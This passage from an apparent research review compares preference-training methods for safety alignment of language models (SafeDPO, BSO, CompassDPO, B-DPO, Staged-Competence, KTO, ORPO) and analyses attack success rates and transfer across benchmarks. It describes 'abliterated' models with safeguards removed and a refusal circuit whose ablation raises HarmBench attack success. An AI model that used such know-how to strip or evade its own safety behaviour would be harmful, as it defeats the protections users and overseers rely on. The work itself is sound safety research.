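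Human safety labels don't guarantee clean pairs either. Kumar and colleagues built a second dataset from BeaverTails, in which people had labelled responses safe or unsafe. They paired each safe response with each unsafe one to the same prompt, up to 50 pairs per prompt, for a total of 45,175 pairs. After standard DPO on data from this set, Llama-3-8B gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one in 63% of held-out pairs, compared with 89% after training on PiKacHHU. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the BeaverTails pairs are noisier. Length may also contribute, because long responses tend to have lower probabilities.

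### Reordering pairs with safety labels

The PiKacHHU filter discards 88% of the pairs, including every pair of two safe responses, which could still teach helpfulness. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, keep these. They start from pairs ranked by helpfulness and use a binary safety label on each response to decide what happens to the pair:

- If the more helpful response is safe, the pair stays as it is.
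- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, they swap the two.
- If both are unsafe, they drop the pair.

This rule removes the pair of burglary instructions. When a refusal is paired with the list of tools, the refusal becomes the chosen response, even if labellers found it unhelpful.

Kim and colleagues derive the rule by looking for the most helpful policy that never gives an unsafe response, a stricter goal than that of RLHF. They set the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity, which makes exp(r / β) zero, so the optimal policy gives these responses a probability of exactly zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, a safe response then beats an unsafe one with certainty, so the pair is swapped where necessary to put the safe response first. The derivation requires the reference model to give safe responses at least some minimum probability on every prompt, which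 is usually the case because the model can refuse. The guarantee holds only for the optimal policy, which a real training run doesn't reach.

SafeDPO also adds a constant, Δ, to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response:

loss = −log σ(margin − Δ)

Kim and colleagues call Δ a "safety margin", but it acts as an offset to the margin that DPO already uses. They prove that Δ does not change the optimal policy, because the optimal margin for a pair of safe and unsafe responses is already infinite, and subtracting a constant leaves it infinite.

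The offset matters a lot in a finite training run. With Δ at 10, the setting in the main experiments, a pair starts with a weight of 0.99995 instead of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.5 only when the margin reaches 10, and with β at 0.1 that requires the odds to grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. The pair therefore keeps almost its full weight throughout training. This is close to the unweighted version of DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. Kim and colleagues found that helpfulness fell at a Δ of 50, and they recommend values up to 10.

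### What SafeDPO achieved

The main experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 pairs from a version of PKU-SafeRLHF and tested it on prompts from the same source. Models from the Peking University project scored each response for harm and for helpfulness. On the helpfulness scale, the model before preference training scores 0 and the model after DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10.

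| How the chosen response was selected | Harmless, Δ = 0 | Harmless, Δ = 10 | Helpfulness, Δ = 0 | Helpfulness, Δ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful | 38.6% | 51.6% | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| More helpful, using only pairs where it is safe | 50.5% | 62.1% | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Safer | 76.8% | 93.9% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| SafeDPO's rule | – | 97.2% | – | 4.9 |

Training the model to prefer the safer response produced far more harmless answers than training it to prefer the more helpful one. This choice of label changed the outcome more than most adjustments to the loss do. If these pairs resemble those that Kumar and colleagues audited, the model learned a good deal of safety from data in which the chosen response was often harmful too, though less so than the rejected one.

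Kim and colleagues credit SafeDPO's results to the reordering of pairs, because without the offset it already performed about as well as Safe RLHF, an earlier method that trains separate models for reward and harm and then uses PPO. Their figures suggest the offset also contributes. Adding it to ordinary DPO on the "safer" labels raised the share of harmless responses by 17 percentage points, to within 3 points of SafeDPO's.

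They also conclude from the second row that filtering alone is not enough. But this filter drops every pair whose safe response is the less helpful one, and these pairs are the most likely to teach refusal. The PiKacHHU filter keeps only pairs that contrast a safe response with an unsafe one, so the result is not evidence against it.

Five human raters assessed two responses to each of 100 test questions. They judged 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe, compared with 93.2% for Safe RLHF and 43% for the starting model, which had no preference training. They found the starting model the most helpful, with 86.8% of its responses helpful compared with 49.9% for SafeDPO, although it had scored lower than SafeDPO in the automatic evaluation. The raters had instructions to ignore safety when judging helpfulness, whereas GPT-4 and the reward model appear to score responses as more helpful when they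 are safe, so "preferred overall" can mean different things even within one study.

SafeDPO was safer on XSTest than DPO trained on the "safer" labels, but it also refused more harmless prompts. It gave no harmful answers to the unsafe prompts and refused 12.4% of the harmless ones, fully or in part. DPO gave harmless answers to 81.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 4% of the harmless ones. With other models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, between 95.5% and 97.9% of SafeDPO's responses were harmless, again on prompts from the training source.

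### Where the offset comes from

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, object that SafeDPO adds its offset as a heuristic instead of deriving it from the training objective. In their derivation, they subtract a finite penalty, C, from the reward of every unsafe response. This multiplies the odds of a safe response against an unsafe one by e^(C/β) in the optimal policy. Fitting those odds with the usual logistic loss gives SafeDPO's formula with C in place of Δ, so the offset is the amount of reward subtracted for an unsafe response.

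This derivation assumes the original helpfulness labels. Because a large C makes training unstable, Nguyen and colleagues first swap and drop pairs as SafeDPO does, and then apply a moderate C. The swapped labels no longer show which response people found more helpful, so the derivation doesn't strictly apply to the method they use.

Their alternative changes how much each pair counts. For a pair with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, define R = e^(C − margin), which is large when the margin is still far below C. The weights are

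SafeDPO: R / (1 + R)

BSO: (R^(1+λ) + R^(−λ)) / 4

The SafeDPO and BSO weights both equal 0.5 when R is 1. When R is 100, SafeDPO gives the pair a weight of 0.99, while BSO with λ at 0.2 gives it a weight of 63. Nguyen and colleagues want this amplification because such pairs carry the clearest safety signal, and they want pairs with equal safety labels to keep roughly their DPO weight.

With their main settings, a C of 30 and a λ of 0.2, the formula gives a pair of one safe and one unsafe response a starting weight of about 10¹⁵. Their training setup limits the overall size of each update, but this does not change the pairs' relative weights. Early in training, pairs with equal safety labels would have almost no effect in any batch that also contains a safe–unsafe pair.

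Nguyen and colleagues report that BSO made Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-3B more helpful and more often harmless than SafeDPO did on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The gain was smaller on the larger model. BSO was also sensitive to its settings, λ and C. On the smaller model, helpfulness and safety both collapsed when λ reached 0.6, and results worsened when C rose to 40 or more.

### When a few pairs dominate the update

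BSO increases the influence of pairs that the model has not yet learned to rank. In *CompassDPO*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) want to reduce that influence because some of those pairs may be mislabelled.

Ordinary DPO weighting can magnify labelling errors. In a batch of ten pairs, nine might each have a margin of 3 and a weight of about 0.05, while one mislabelled pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of about 0.95. The mislabelled pair then supplies about 69% of the total weight and pushes the model in the wrong direction.

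Liu and colleagues call the concentration of an update on a few pairs "gradient dominance". To observe it, they ran DPO on Pythia-2.8B for three passes through the data and tracked the 30% of pairs in each batch with the most gradient energy, a measure of influence on the update. These pairs' share of the energy rose during training, while accuracy on validation pairs stalled or fell. Hard pairs make up more of each DPO update as training goes on even when every label is correct, so the rise alone doesn't show that the labels are bad. The main experiments used only one pass, so the concentration had less time to build up.

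CompassDPO makes two corrections, both guided by the margin. One blends the loss for a suspicious pair with the loss for the same pair with its label reversed:

mixed loss = (1 − w) × [−log σ(margin)] + w × [−log σ(−margin)]

A blending weight w of 0 leaves the pair's label unchanged, and a w of 1 reverses it. Only a few pairs with strongly negative margins receive a w above 0, and the average w in a batch cannot exceed 0.3. Blending starts after 30% of the training run because early margins are unreliable. Without this delay, the method could do worse than ordinary DPO.

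The other correction limits large losses. It moves any loss above the 70th percentile of its batch part of the way down to that threshold, and moves it further when the batch contains many negative margins. On Pythia-2.8B, this correction alone helped more than the blending alone. Liu and colleagues also tried removing the large losses altogether on Llama-3.2-3B. Some safety scores improved slightly, but general ability fell and over-refusal rose, so some of the high-loss pairs were evidently useful for training.

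A negative margin can also arise when the label is right and training has moved the model towards the harmful response. Reversing that label would reinforce the error. Liu and colleagues found that performance dropped when they allowed too much blending, and they attribute the drop to the blending damaging difficult or nearly tied pairs.

To test the method against known errors, they reversed a fixed share of the training labels at random. The table gives the attack success rate of Pythia-2.8B on unaltered test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, as measured by the safety classifier MD-Judge. Before any preference training, the rate was 73.3%. Of the two rival methods shown, rDPO corrects for an assumed rate of reversed labels, and Dr.DPO uses a loss that is less sensitive to high-loss pairs.

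| Method | No labels reversed | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 57.1% | 60.8% | 66.3% | 69.1% |
| rDPO | 57.8% | 59.0% | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Dr.DPO | 17.0% | 19.9% | 24.6% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 13.0% | 17.0% | 18.9% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO had the lowest rate at every level of noise. It led DPO by 44 points with the original labels and by 47 points with 30% of them reversed, so most of its lead did not depend on the added noise. Over that range, the rate rose by 12 points for DPO, 9 for CompassDPO and 8 for rDPO. CompassDPO may have led with the original labels because it handles errors already in the data well, or because limiting large losses helps for reasons unrelated to wrong labels.

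The size of the gap also depends on the judge and the model. With the original labels, the rates were 19.2% for DPO and 3.0% for CompassDPO when judged by a second classifier, Nemotron Safety Guard. On Llama-3.2-3B, the rate for ordinary DPO was only 11.3% by MD-Judge, which left less room for improvement. Random reversals also differ from the main fault found in the audit of PKU-SafeRLHF, where both responses are usually unsafe, so swapping them would not produce a safe choice.

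BSO and CompassDPO treat similar pairs in opposite ways, and neither study tests the other's method. Amplifying a hard pair makes sense if its label is reliable. BSO supports that assumption with a separate safety label for each response, whereas CompassDPO uses only the preference between the two responses.

### Whether a model grasps both responses equally

A correct label may not be enough if the model processes the two responses differently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, measured this difference with a score they call mutual information:

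I(x, y) = H(y) − H(y | x)

H(y) is the model's average uncertainty about each next token when it does not see the prompt, and H(y | x) is the same average when it does. The score is the difference, so if the prompt reduces the uncertainty from 2.0 to 1.4, the score is 0.6. Zhao and colleagues treat a higher score as better comprehension, which is generous because the score measures how much the prompt helps the model predict text. A refusal that repeats the prompt's wording could score well even if the model does not understand why the request is harmful.

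Zhao and colleagues applied the measure to 20,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, half with safe prompts and half with unsafe ones, using Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. The chosen response tended to have the higher score when the prompt was unsafe and the lower score when it was safe. They then split the pairs at the median gap between the two scores, keeping the same mix of safe and unsafe prompts in each half, and ran standard DPO on each half separately.

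The half with small gaps produced slightly better models, even though the half with large gaps produced larger margins during training. For Mistral, the small-gap half was ahead by 1.28% on StrongREJECT and 4% on XSTest. It also led by 1.35% on AdvGLUE and 0.45% on HHH, two general benchmarks. Qwen2 showed a similar pattern on safety and little difference in general performance.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that unequal comprehension causes overfitting. Larger training margins with worse test results fit that explanation, but the two halves contain different pairs, and some pairs are easier to separate. A brief refusal and a long set of instructions, for example, may differ in both their scores and their margins because of length or style. The experiment would demonstrate overfitting if margins grew on the training pairs while stalling or shrinking on held-out pairs of the same kind. Isolating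 the effect of unequal scores would require halves matched for length, topic and label quality.

The differences are also small compared with ordinary variation between training runs. When Kumar and colleagues repeated standard DPO with three random seeds, the standard deviation of the harmful response rate ranged from 0.2 to 10.3 points, depending on the model and benchmark. They used different models and tests, but a gain of 1.28% from one split of the data is weak evidence on its own.

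Zhao and colleagues built a method called B-DPO on this finding. It offers a better test because it keeps all the pairs and changes only how their responses are weighted. It multiplies each response's implicit reward by a weight, which is lower for the response with the higher score. If the chosen response scores 0.6 and the rejected one 0.2, the simplest version of the formula gives the chosen response a weight of 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5. Zhao and colleagues report an 8.01% improvement over baseline methods on StrongREJECT for Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

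Even this gain could come from extra suppression of unsafe responses, whatever the model comprehends. On unsafe prompts, where the safe response usually has the higher score, B-DPO pushes the unsafe response down harder than it pushes the safe one up. Yan and colleagues had adjusted DPO in the opposite direction, weakening the push on rejected responses. Applying the same average weights to every pair, regardless of its scores, would show whether the balancing itself matters.

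## How much safety carries over to other benchmarks

Measuring how much safety carries over requires the attack success rate before and after training, on both in-domain and out-of-domain prompts. Comparing only the final rates can mislead, because some benchmarks draw more harmful responses than others from almost any model. A fairer comparison uses the proportional reduction, which is the fall in the rate divided by its starting value. If training cuts the rate from 60% to 20% on in-domain prompts and from 90% to 30% on out-of-domain prompts, it has removed two thirds of the harmful responses in both cases. By this measure, the safety gain has carried over fully, although the out-of-domain rate is still higher.

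### One training set and five test sets

Liu and colleagues, who developed CompassDPO to limit the influence of suspicious pairs, also report all four numbers for ordinary DPO. They trained four models on about 27,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and tested them on prompts from that dataset and four others. None of the models had previously had safety training through RLHF. The table shows the attack success rates of Llama-3-8B before and after ordinary DPO, according to two judges.

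| Test prompts | MD-Judge: before | After | Cut | Nemotron Safety Guard: before | After | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (in-domain) | 67.5% | 26.6% | 61% | 24.7% | 14.4% | 42% |
| Do-Not-Answer | 54.6% | 14.2% | 74% | 12.4% | 7.8% | 37% |
| HarmBench | 87.5% | 41.0% | 53% | 23.5% | 28.5% | rose by 21% |
| HH-RLHF | 65.1% | 23.1% | 65% | 19.9% | 10.3% | 48% |
| SALAD-Bench | 73.1% | 31.6% | 57% | 23.3% | 19.8% | 15% |

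By MD-Judge's labels, the safety gain carried over almost completely. Averaged over the four external benchmarks, the rate of unsafe responses fell from 70.1% to 27.4%, a relative reduction of 61%, the same as in-domain. HarmBench had the smallest reduction, but it contributed only 200 prompts, so its final rate of 41.0% has a sampling error of about 7 points either way.

The other three models show the same pattern. This table gives the proportional cut after ordinary DPO, using the average rate over the four external benchmarks:

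| Model | MD-Judge: in-domain | MD-Judge: external | Nemotron: in-domain | Nemotron: external |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 22% | 21% | 29% | 30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 83% | 85% | 67% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 61% | 61% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 36% | 45% | 47% |

The models differ greatly in how much safer they became, but in seven of the eight comparisons the reduction on external benchmarks is about as large as the in-domain reduction, or larger. The exception is Llama-3-8B as judged by Nemotron.

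Prompts that appear in both training and test data could distort these results. Liu and colleagues don't report checking whether any external test prompts also occur in the training data, and such overlap would make transfer look better than it is. Overlap within PKU-SafeRLHF would inflate the in-domain result, making transfer look worse by comparison. The 2,989 test pairs contain only 798 different prompts, so a split that doesn't keep each prompt's pairs together would put some prompts in both training and test data.

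### What the second judge changes

On HarmBench, the two judges' labels conflict on whether DPO made Llama-3-8B safer. MD-Judge labelled 175 of the 200 responses unsafe before training and 82 after, while Nemotron labelled 47 unsafe before and 57 after. A rise of 10 could easily be due to chance, so Nemotron's labels don't show that DPO made the model more harmful, but they also give no sign that safety carried over to this benchmark. For the other three models, the share of HarmBench responses that Nemotron labelled unsafe fell by between about 50% and 85%.

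Before training, at least 128 of the 200 responses were unsafe according to MD-Judge but safe according to Nemotron. One possible reason is that a model with no instruction training often gives vague or muddled answers. Many of these would pass a judge that checks for usable harmful help but fail one that checks for a clear refusal.

The supervised fine-tuning results fit this explanation. After Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to imitate the chosen responses, many of which may be harmful, the share of its HarmBench responses that Nemotron flagged rose from 23.5% to 81.5%. The share that MD-Judge flagged rose only from 87.5% to 93.5%. If Nemotron mainly detects usable help, DPO may have taught the model to decline some requests and answer others more coherently, leaving Nemotron's count nearly unchanged. Human labels for the same responses would settle the question.

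In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, but they used a third judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. The attack success rate on 159 HarmBench prompts fell from 50.3% to 17.0%. Across the two studies and three judges, the same pretrained model's attack success rate before DPO was 23.5%, 50.3% or 87.5%. The studies also used different prompts and training settings, so the judges don't account for the whole difference. Still, a reported percentage cut in HarmBench failures from DPO means little without the name of the judge.

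### Failures of transfer and failures of fitting

After ordinary DPO, Llama-3-8B still gave harmful responses to 41.0% of HarmBench prompts, according to MD-Judge's labels. The model may have learned to handle the training prompts but not these, or it may never have learned to handle the training prompts well.

Two other methods that Liu and colleagues trained on the same pairs, rDPO and Dr.DPO, help to separate the possibilities. Both are designed to tolerate unreliable labels. The rates are again for Llama-3-8B as judged by MD-Judge:

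| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | Do-Not-Answer | HarmBench | HH-RLHF | SALAD-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.6% | 14.2% | 41.0% | 23.1% | 31.6% |
| rDPO | 6.6% | 1.2% | 6.0% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Dr.DPO | 4.4% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 3.5% |
| CompassDPO | 4.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 3.3% |

The training pairs evidently contain enough information to bring the HarmBench rate down to a few per cent. Methods that did well in-domain also did well elsewhere, and ordinary DPO still gave harmful responses to more than a quarter of the in-domain prompts. Most of its remaining failures therefore look like failures to fit the training data. Part of the other methods' advantage may come from refusing more requests of every kind, since Dr.DPO and CompassDPO both refused more harmless requests than DPO did on Llama-3.2-3B.

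Liu and colleagues blame the poor fit on unreliable pairs that dominate the updates. Too little training could also explain it, because every method made only one pass through the data. They found that ordinary DPO did worse on Llama-3.2-3B as the batch size grew, and they suggest that large batches mix more conflicting signals. But larger batches also mean fewer updates per pass, so undertraining would produce the same trend unless they compensated for the missing updates.

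The evidence on whether longer training helps is mixed. Ranking accuracy stalled in their three-pass run on Pythia-2.8B, which counts against undertraining, although ranking accuracy does not measure harmful responses. Yu and colleagues also made three passes, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the full model. Their Qwen2.5-7B gave no harmful responses to the 159 HarmBench prompts. In Liu and colleagues' study, the same starting model had a harmful response rate of 32.5% or 14.0% after DPO, depending on the judge. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the extra passes alone, but Yu and colleagues' result shows that ordinary DPO on this source of pairs can reach a very low rate.

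### Relearning safety after its removal

Kumar and colleagues tested transfer on "abliterated" versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, whose built-in safeguards other developers had removed. These models gave harmful responses to 73% to 94% of the prompts in each benchmark. The researchers then trained them with LoRA on about 7,400 pairs from PiKacHHU, their filtered mixture of PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF.

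They compared standard DPO with a method called Staged-Competence, which presents easy pairs before hard ones. To score a pair's difficulty, the starting model first answers the prompt. A small sentence encoder then turns this answer and the pair's two responses into lists of numbers, called embeddings, whose cosine similarity measures how alike two texts are:

score = cos(model's answer, safe response) − cos(model's answer, unsafe response)

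If the two similarities are 0.7 and 0.4, the score is 0.3, and the pair counts as fairly easy because the model already answers somewhat as it should. A pair with a negative score counts as hard.

Training then runs in three stages, one for each third of the pairs from easiest to hardest. Within a stage, only a growing share of the pairs is available for sampling:

share available = √((1 − c₀²) × t / T + c₀²)

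Here t is the current step, T is the number of steps in the stage, and c₀ is 0.01. A quarter of the way through a stage, the easiest half of its pairs is available. At the end of each stage, the current policy becomes the reference model for the next.

The table gives harmful response rates, with the mean and standard deviation over three training seeds:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
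|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 90.0% | 28.9% ± 1.6 | 20.6% ± 1.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, AdvBench | 93.8% | 15.6% ± 1.0 | 7.8% ± 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, HEx-PHI | 92.7% | 22.1% ± 2.4 | 13.4% ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, SORRY-Bench | 85.3% | 35.2% ± 6.1 | 18.4% ± 3.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench | 94.4% | 45.9% ± 10.3 | 9.7% ± 4.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, HEx-PHI | 86.3% | 33.3% ± 5.3 | 11.8% ± 3.3 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, SORRY-Bench | 74.2% | 17.8% ± 0.8 | 6.6% ± 1.2 |
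| Yi-1.5-9B, AdvBench | 73.1% | 2.1% ± 0.2 | 0.3% ± 0.1 |
| Yi-1.5-9B, HEx-PHI | 74.3% | 10.9% ± 1.8 | 0.8% ± 0.4 |

Standard DPO carried a good deal of safety over to these benchmarks, cutting the average rate by 72%, from 84.9% to 23.5%. Staged-Competence lowered the average further, to 9.9%, and improved on standard DPO in all nine cases. Changing the seed, which set the order of the training examples and the starting values of the added parameters, moved standard DPO's AdvBench rate on Qwen3-8B by about 10 points, so a single run on that model could be misleading.

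### What in the curriculum helped

Regardless of difficulty, replacing the reference model resets every margin to zero, and the loss then measures change from the latest policy. The final policy can therefore move further from the starting model than it could in a single stage of DPO. During training, the average gap between the log-probabilities of the safe and unsafe responses grew to about 2.5 times the gap under standard DPO.

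Three partial versions of the method show how much each component contributed:

| Method | Average harmful response rate |
|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages with reference updates, random order within each stage | 19.1% |
| Growing share of available pairs, one stage and fixed reference | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | 9.9% |

Updating the reference model while ordering the pairs randomly helped only a little, so greater distance from the starting model can't explain the whole gain. The growing pool helped most, but it also makes the model see easy pairs more often than hard ones. A run with the same schedule but randomly assigned difficulty scores would show whether the ordering matters or whether the repetition is enough.

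### Why ranking accuracy cannot show the gap

For their in-domain test, Kumar and colleagues used held-out pairs from PiKacHHU and measured how often the model gave the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one, not how often it responded harmfully. The rate was 88.9% with standard DPO and 90.0% with Staged-Competence on Llama-3-8B, 86.1% and 88.8% on Qwen3-8B, and 83.6% and 85.3% on Yi-1.5-9B.

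The study does not directly measure the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain safety, because subtracting a harmful response rate from a ranking accuracy gives nothing meaningful. Staged-Competence may have improved transfer, or it may have made the models safer on every kind of prompt, including those from the training source. Sampling responses to the held-out PiKacHHU prompts and scoring them with the same judge would distinguish these two possibilities.

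Ranking accuracy also poorly predicted how the models behaved. Yi-1.5-9B had the lowest accuracy after standard DPO but the lowest harmful response rates. On Qwen3-8B, the version with stages, reference updates and random order had the highest accuracy of any method, 89.2%, but an average harmful response rate of 34.1%. Staged-Competence had a similar accuracy, 88.8%, but a rate of 13.3%.

A much larger difference in ranking accuracy did coincide with a difference in safety. Llama-3-8B learned to rank the BeaverTails pairs much less accurately, and after standard DPO on them its average harmful response rate was 72.2%. PiKacHHU lowered the rate to 22.2% with roughly a quarter as many pairs. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 58.5% with BeaverTails and 38.1% with PiKacHHU. A model that fits its training pairs poorly seems to gain little safety that could carry over. The BeaverTails figures come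 from single runs, and the pairs cover only 4,617 prompts, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

### Unfamiliar wording and rare categories

The classifier could tell the training prompts from the benchmark prompts almost perfectly. This shows that the two sets differ and rules out large-scale copying of test prompts into the training data, since no classifier could separate identical prompts. A second sentence encoder gave nearly the same result, with scores between 0.960 and 0.995.

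The measured difference between a benchmark and the training data didn't predict how often DPO failed on that benchmark. AdvBench was the easiest for a classifier to tell apart from the training data, but for Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B it had the lowest harmful response rate of the three benchmarks after standard DPO. For Qwen3-8B it had the highest. A classifier can pick up a uniform style, such as AdvBench's blunt commands, that doesn't affect whether a model recognises the harm.

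Topic was more informative. Kumar and colleagues sorted the prompts by harm category and pooled the results of the three models. In categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, standard DPO left a harmful response rate of 29.7%. In the more common categories the rate was 16.5%. The table shows some of the individual categories:

| Harm category | Share of training prompts | Standard DPO | Staged-Competence |
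|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Other, or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

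Rarity can't be the only cause. Child sexual abuse was the rarest category and produced no harmful responses, while prompts that were "not clearly harmful" were common in training and had the highest rate. Harmful responses also seem more likely when the harm is less obvious, and it is less obvious in political campaigning and professional advice than in malware. Without those two categories and the "not clearly harmful" group, the rates are about 27% for rare categories and 14% for common ones, so most of the difference remains. Some of it may have existed before training, but Kumar and colleagues don't report earlier rates by category.

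They emphasise that Staged-Competence helped most in the rare categories, where it lowered the failure rate by 22.2 points relative to standard DPO, compared with 12.1 in the common ones. But the proportional reductions were nearly equal, at 75% and 73%. The point drop was larger in the rare categories because standard DPO failed more often there.

### Model size and existing safety training

Kumar and colleagues repeated the comparison on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Staged-Competence had a lower average harmful response rate than standard DPO, by 1.6 percentage points on the smallest model, 13 on the middle one and 29 on the largest. The gap widened because standard DPO did worse on the larger models, while Staged-Competence's rate stayed between 2% and 8%. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the curriculum helps more as model size increases.

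This trend is based on one training run per size. At 8 billion parameters, Staged-Competence had an average rate of about 4% in that single run, against 13.3% over three seeds in the main experiment, which used a different data split with somewhat less training data. The models also came from different developers: one produced the abliterated versions with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and another produced the version with 8 billion. If the second developer removed the safeguards more thoroughly, the largest model would have had more to relearn under standard DPO. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how DPO would carry over at 70 billion parameters or more.

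The study also applied both methods to the original releases, which still had their safety training. After standard DPO, harmful response rates were between 5.1% and 6.7% on SORRY-Bench and below 1% on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. After Staged-Competence, the SORRY-Bench rates were between 3.3% and 4.9%. Kumar and colleagues say that these models already refused almost everything in the benchmarks, so neither method could improve them much.

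These results differ sharply from those of Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, in which DPO made such models less safe, plausibly because most of the pairs in that experiment were two refusals, whereas PiKacHHU contains only contrasting pairs.

### DPO compared with PPO, KTO and ORPO

A comparison of training methods shows that the amount of safety that carries over does not always follow the amount learned in-domain, although it broadly did in all the results so far. Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, trained the original LLaMA-7B with four preference methods. They used 10,796 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, each with one response labelled safe and the other unsafe, and about 9,700 general instruction-following examples.

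Besides DPO and PPO, they tested two other offline methods. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses responses individually marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning and uses no reference model. The main safety measure was the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answered instead of refusing. The external prompts came from the BeaverTails evaluation set and DataAdvisor, a collection of safety prompts generated by a language model.

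| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (in-domain) | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before preference training | 17.4% | 57.9% | 91.4% |
| DPO | 1.9% | 12.6% | 2.6% |
| PPO | 6.1% | 18.0% | 0.4% |
| KTO | 4.5% | 31.2% | 37.1% |
| ORPO | 7.4% | 39.0% | 50.1% |

KTO did better than PPO in-domain but much worse on both external sets. Poor fitting can't explain that, so it was a failure of transfer. DPO's proportional cut was 89% in-domain, 78% on BeaverTails and 97% on DataAdvisor, while KTO's was 74%, 46% and 59%. DPO, KTO and ORPO all train offline, so training on fixed data does not by itself determine how well a method's safety carries over.

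The reason for KTO's weakness is less clear. Janiak and colleagues used a β of 0.5 for KTO and 0.1 for DPO. If β restrains both methods similarly, KTO's policy stayed closer to the supervised model, which had almost no safety on DataAdvisor prompts. Training with both methods at several values of β would test whether this explains KTO's weakness. Janiak and colleagues suspect that the supervised part of ORPO's loss explains that method's weakness.

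They also computed a generalisation gap, the in-domain safety score minus the out-of-domain score. The safety score combines false acceptances, false refusals and how harmless the answer is compared with a reference answer. At low sampling randomness, DPO's gap was 0.077 for BeaverTails and zero for DataAdvisor, while PPO's gaps were 0.092 and −0.046 respectively. The gaps for KTO and ORPO ranged from 0.177 to 0.275.

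These gaps probably overstate the loss of safety on unfamiliar prompts. For the in-domain test, Janiak and colleagues kept only prompts for which both responses in the dataset were safe, which would tend to select mild requests. Consistent with this, the supervised model wrongly accepted only 17.4% of the in-domain requests but more than half of the others. Unlike the gaps, the proportional cuts allow for some of this difference in difficulty.

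The judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, matched human safety labels 98.4% of the time. BeaverTails overlaps with PKU-SafeRLHF, which makes it a weaker out-of-domain test. Kumar and colleagues found enough overlap that they excluded shared prompts from their BeaverTails training set. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that truly separate safety datasets are hard to find. DataAdvisor has no such link to PKU-SafeRLHF, and DPO did better on it than on BeaverTails.

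Janiak and colleagues trained DPO on only contrasting pairs for five passes and got an in-domain rate of 1.9%, whereas Liu and colleagues trained on all the pairs for one pass and got 26.6%. The models, judges and test prompts differ, but the comparison suggests that cleaner data and longer training let ordinary DPO fit much better.

### Other languages

*Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) had already shown transfer across a much larger change in the input, a change of language. Li, Yong and Bach trained multilingual models with DPO on English preference pairs only, then had them continue text in other languages. The probability of a toxic continuation from mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across 17 languages.

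The toxicity result shows that the effects of DPO can carry over to other languages, but it doesn't establish that refusals do. A model can avoid insults when continuing a text by making certain kinds of words less likely, whereas refusing a harmful request requires it to recognise what the user wants.

### A refusal mechanism that exists before training

A few thousand preference pairs may affect prompts on unfamiliar topics because DPO strengthens a general ability to refuse that the model already has. Yu and colleagues looked for such an ability in pretrained models, which refuse some harmful requests even without safety training. They searched for a "refusal circuit", a small set of units that produces refusals on its own while the rest of the model complies.

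Researchers found a circuit in each of three models that made up less than 1% of the units searched. Switching it off in Llama-3-8B raised the HarmBench attack success rate from 48.4% to 91.2%, while switching off the same number of random units raised it only to 49.1%. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the circuit raised the rate from 32.7% to 88.7%, but switching off random units also raised it, to 64.2%, so general damage explains part of the effect.

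In a small test, the models refused all of the harmful BeaverTails prompts when everything outside the circuit was switched off. But the circuit's units were selected for producing refusals, so a model reduced to them might refuse harmless prompts too, which weakens this evidence. Repeated searches in the same model found different circuits that shared only about a quarter of their units, so the ability to refuse seems to be spread over many overlapping parts of the model.

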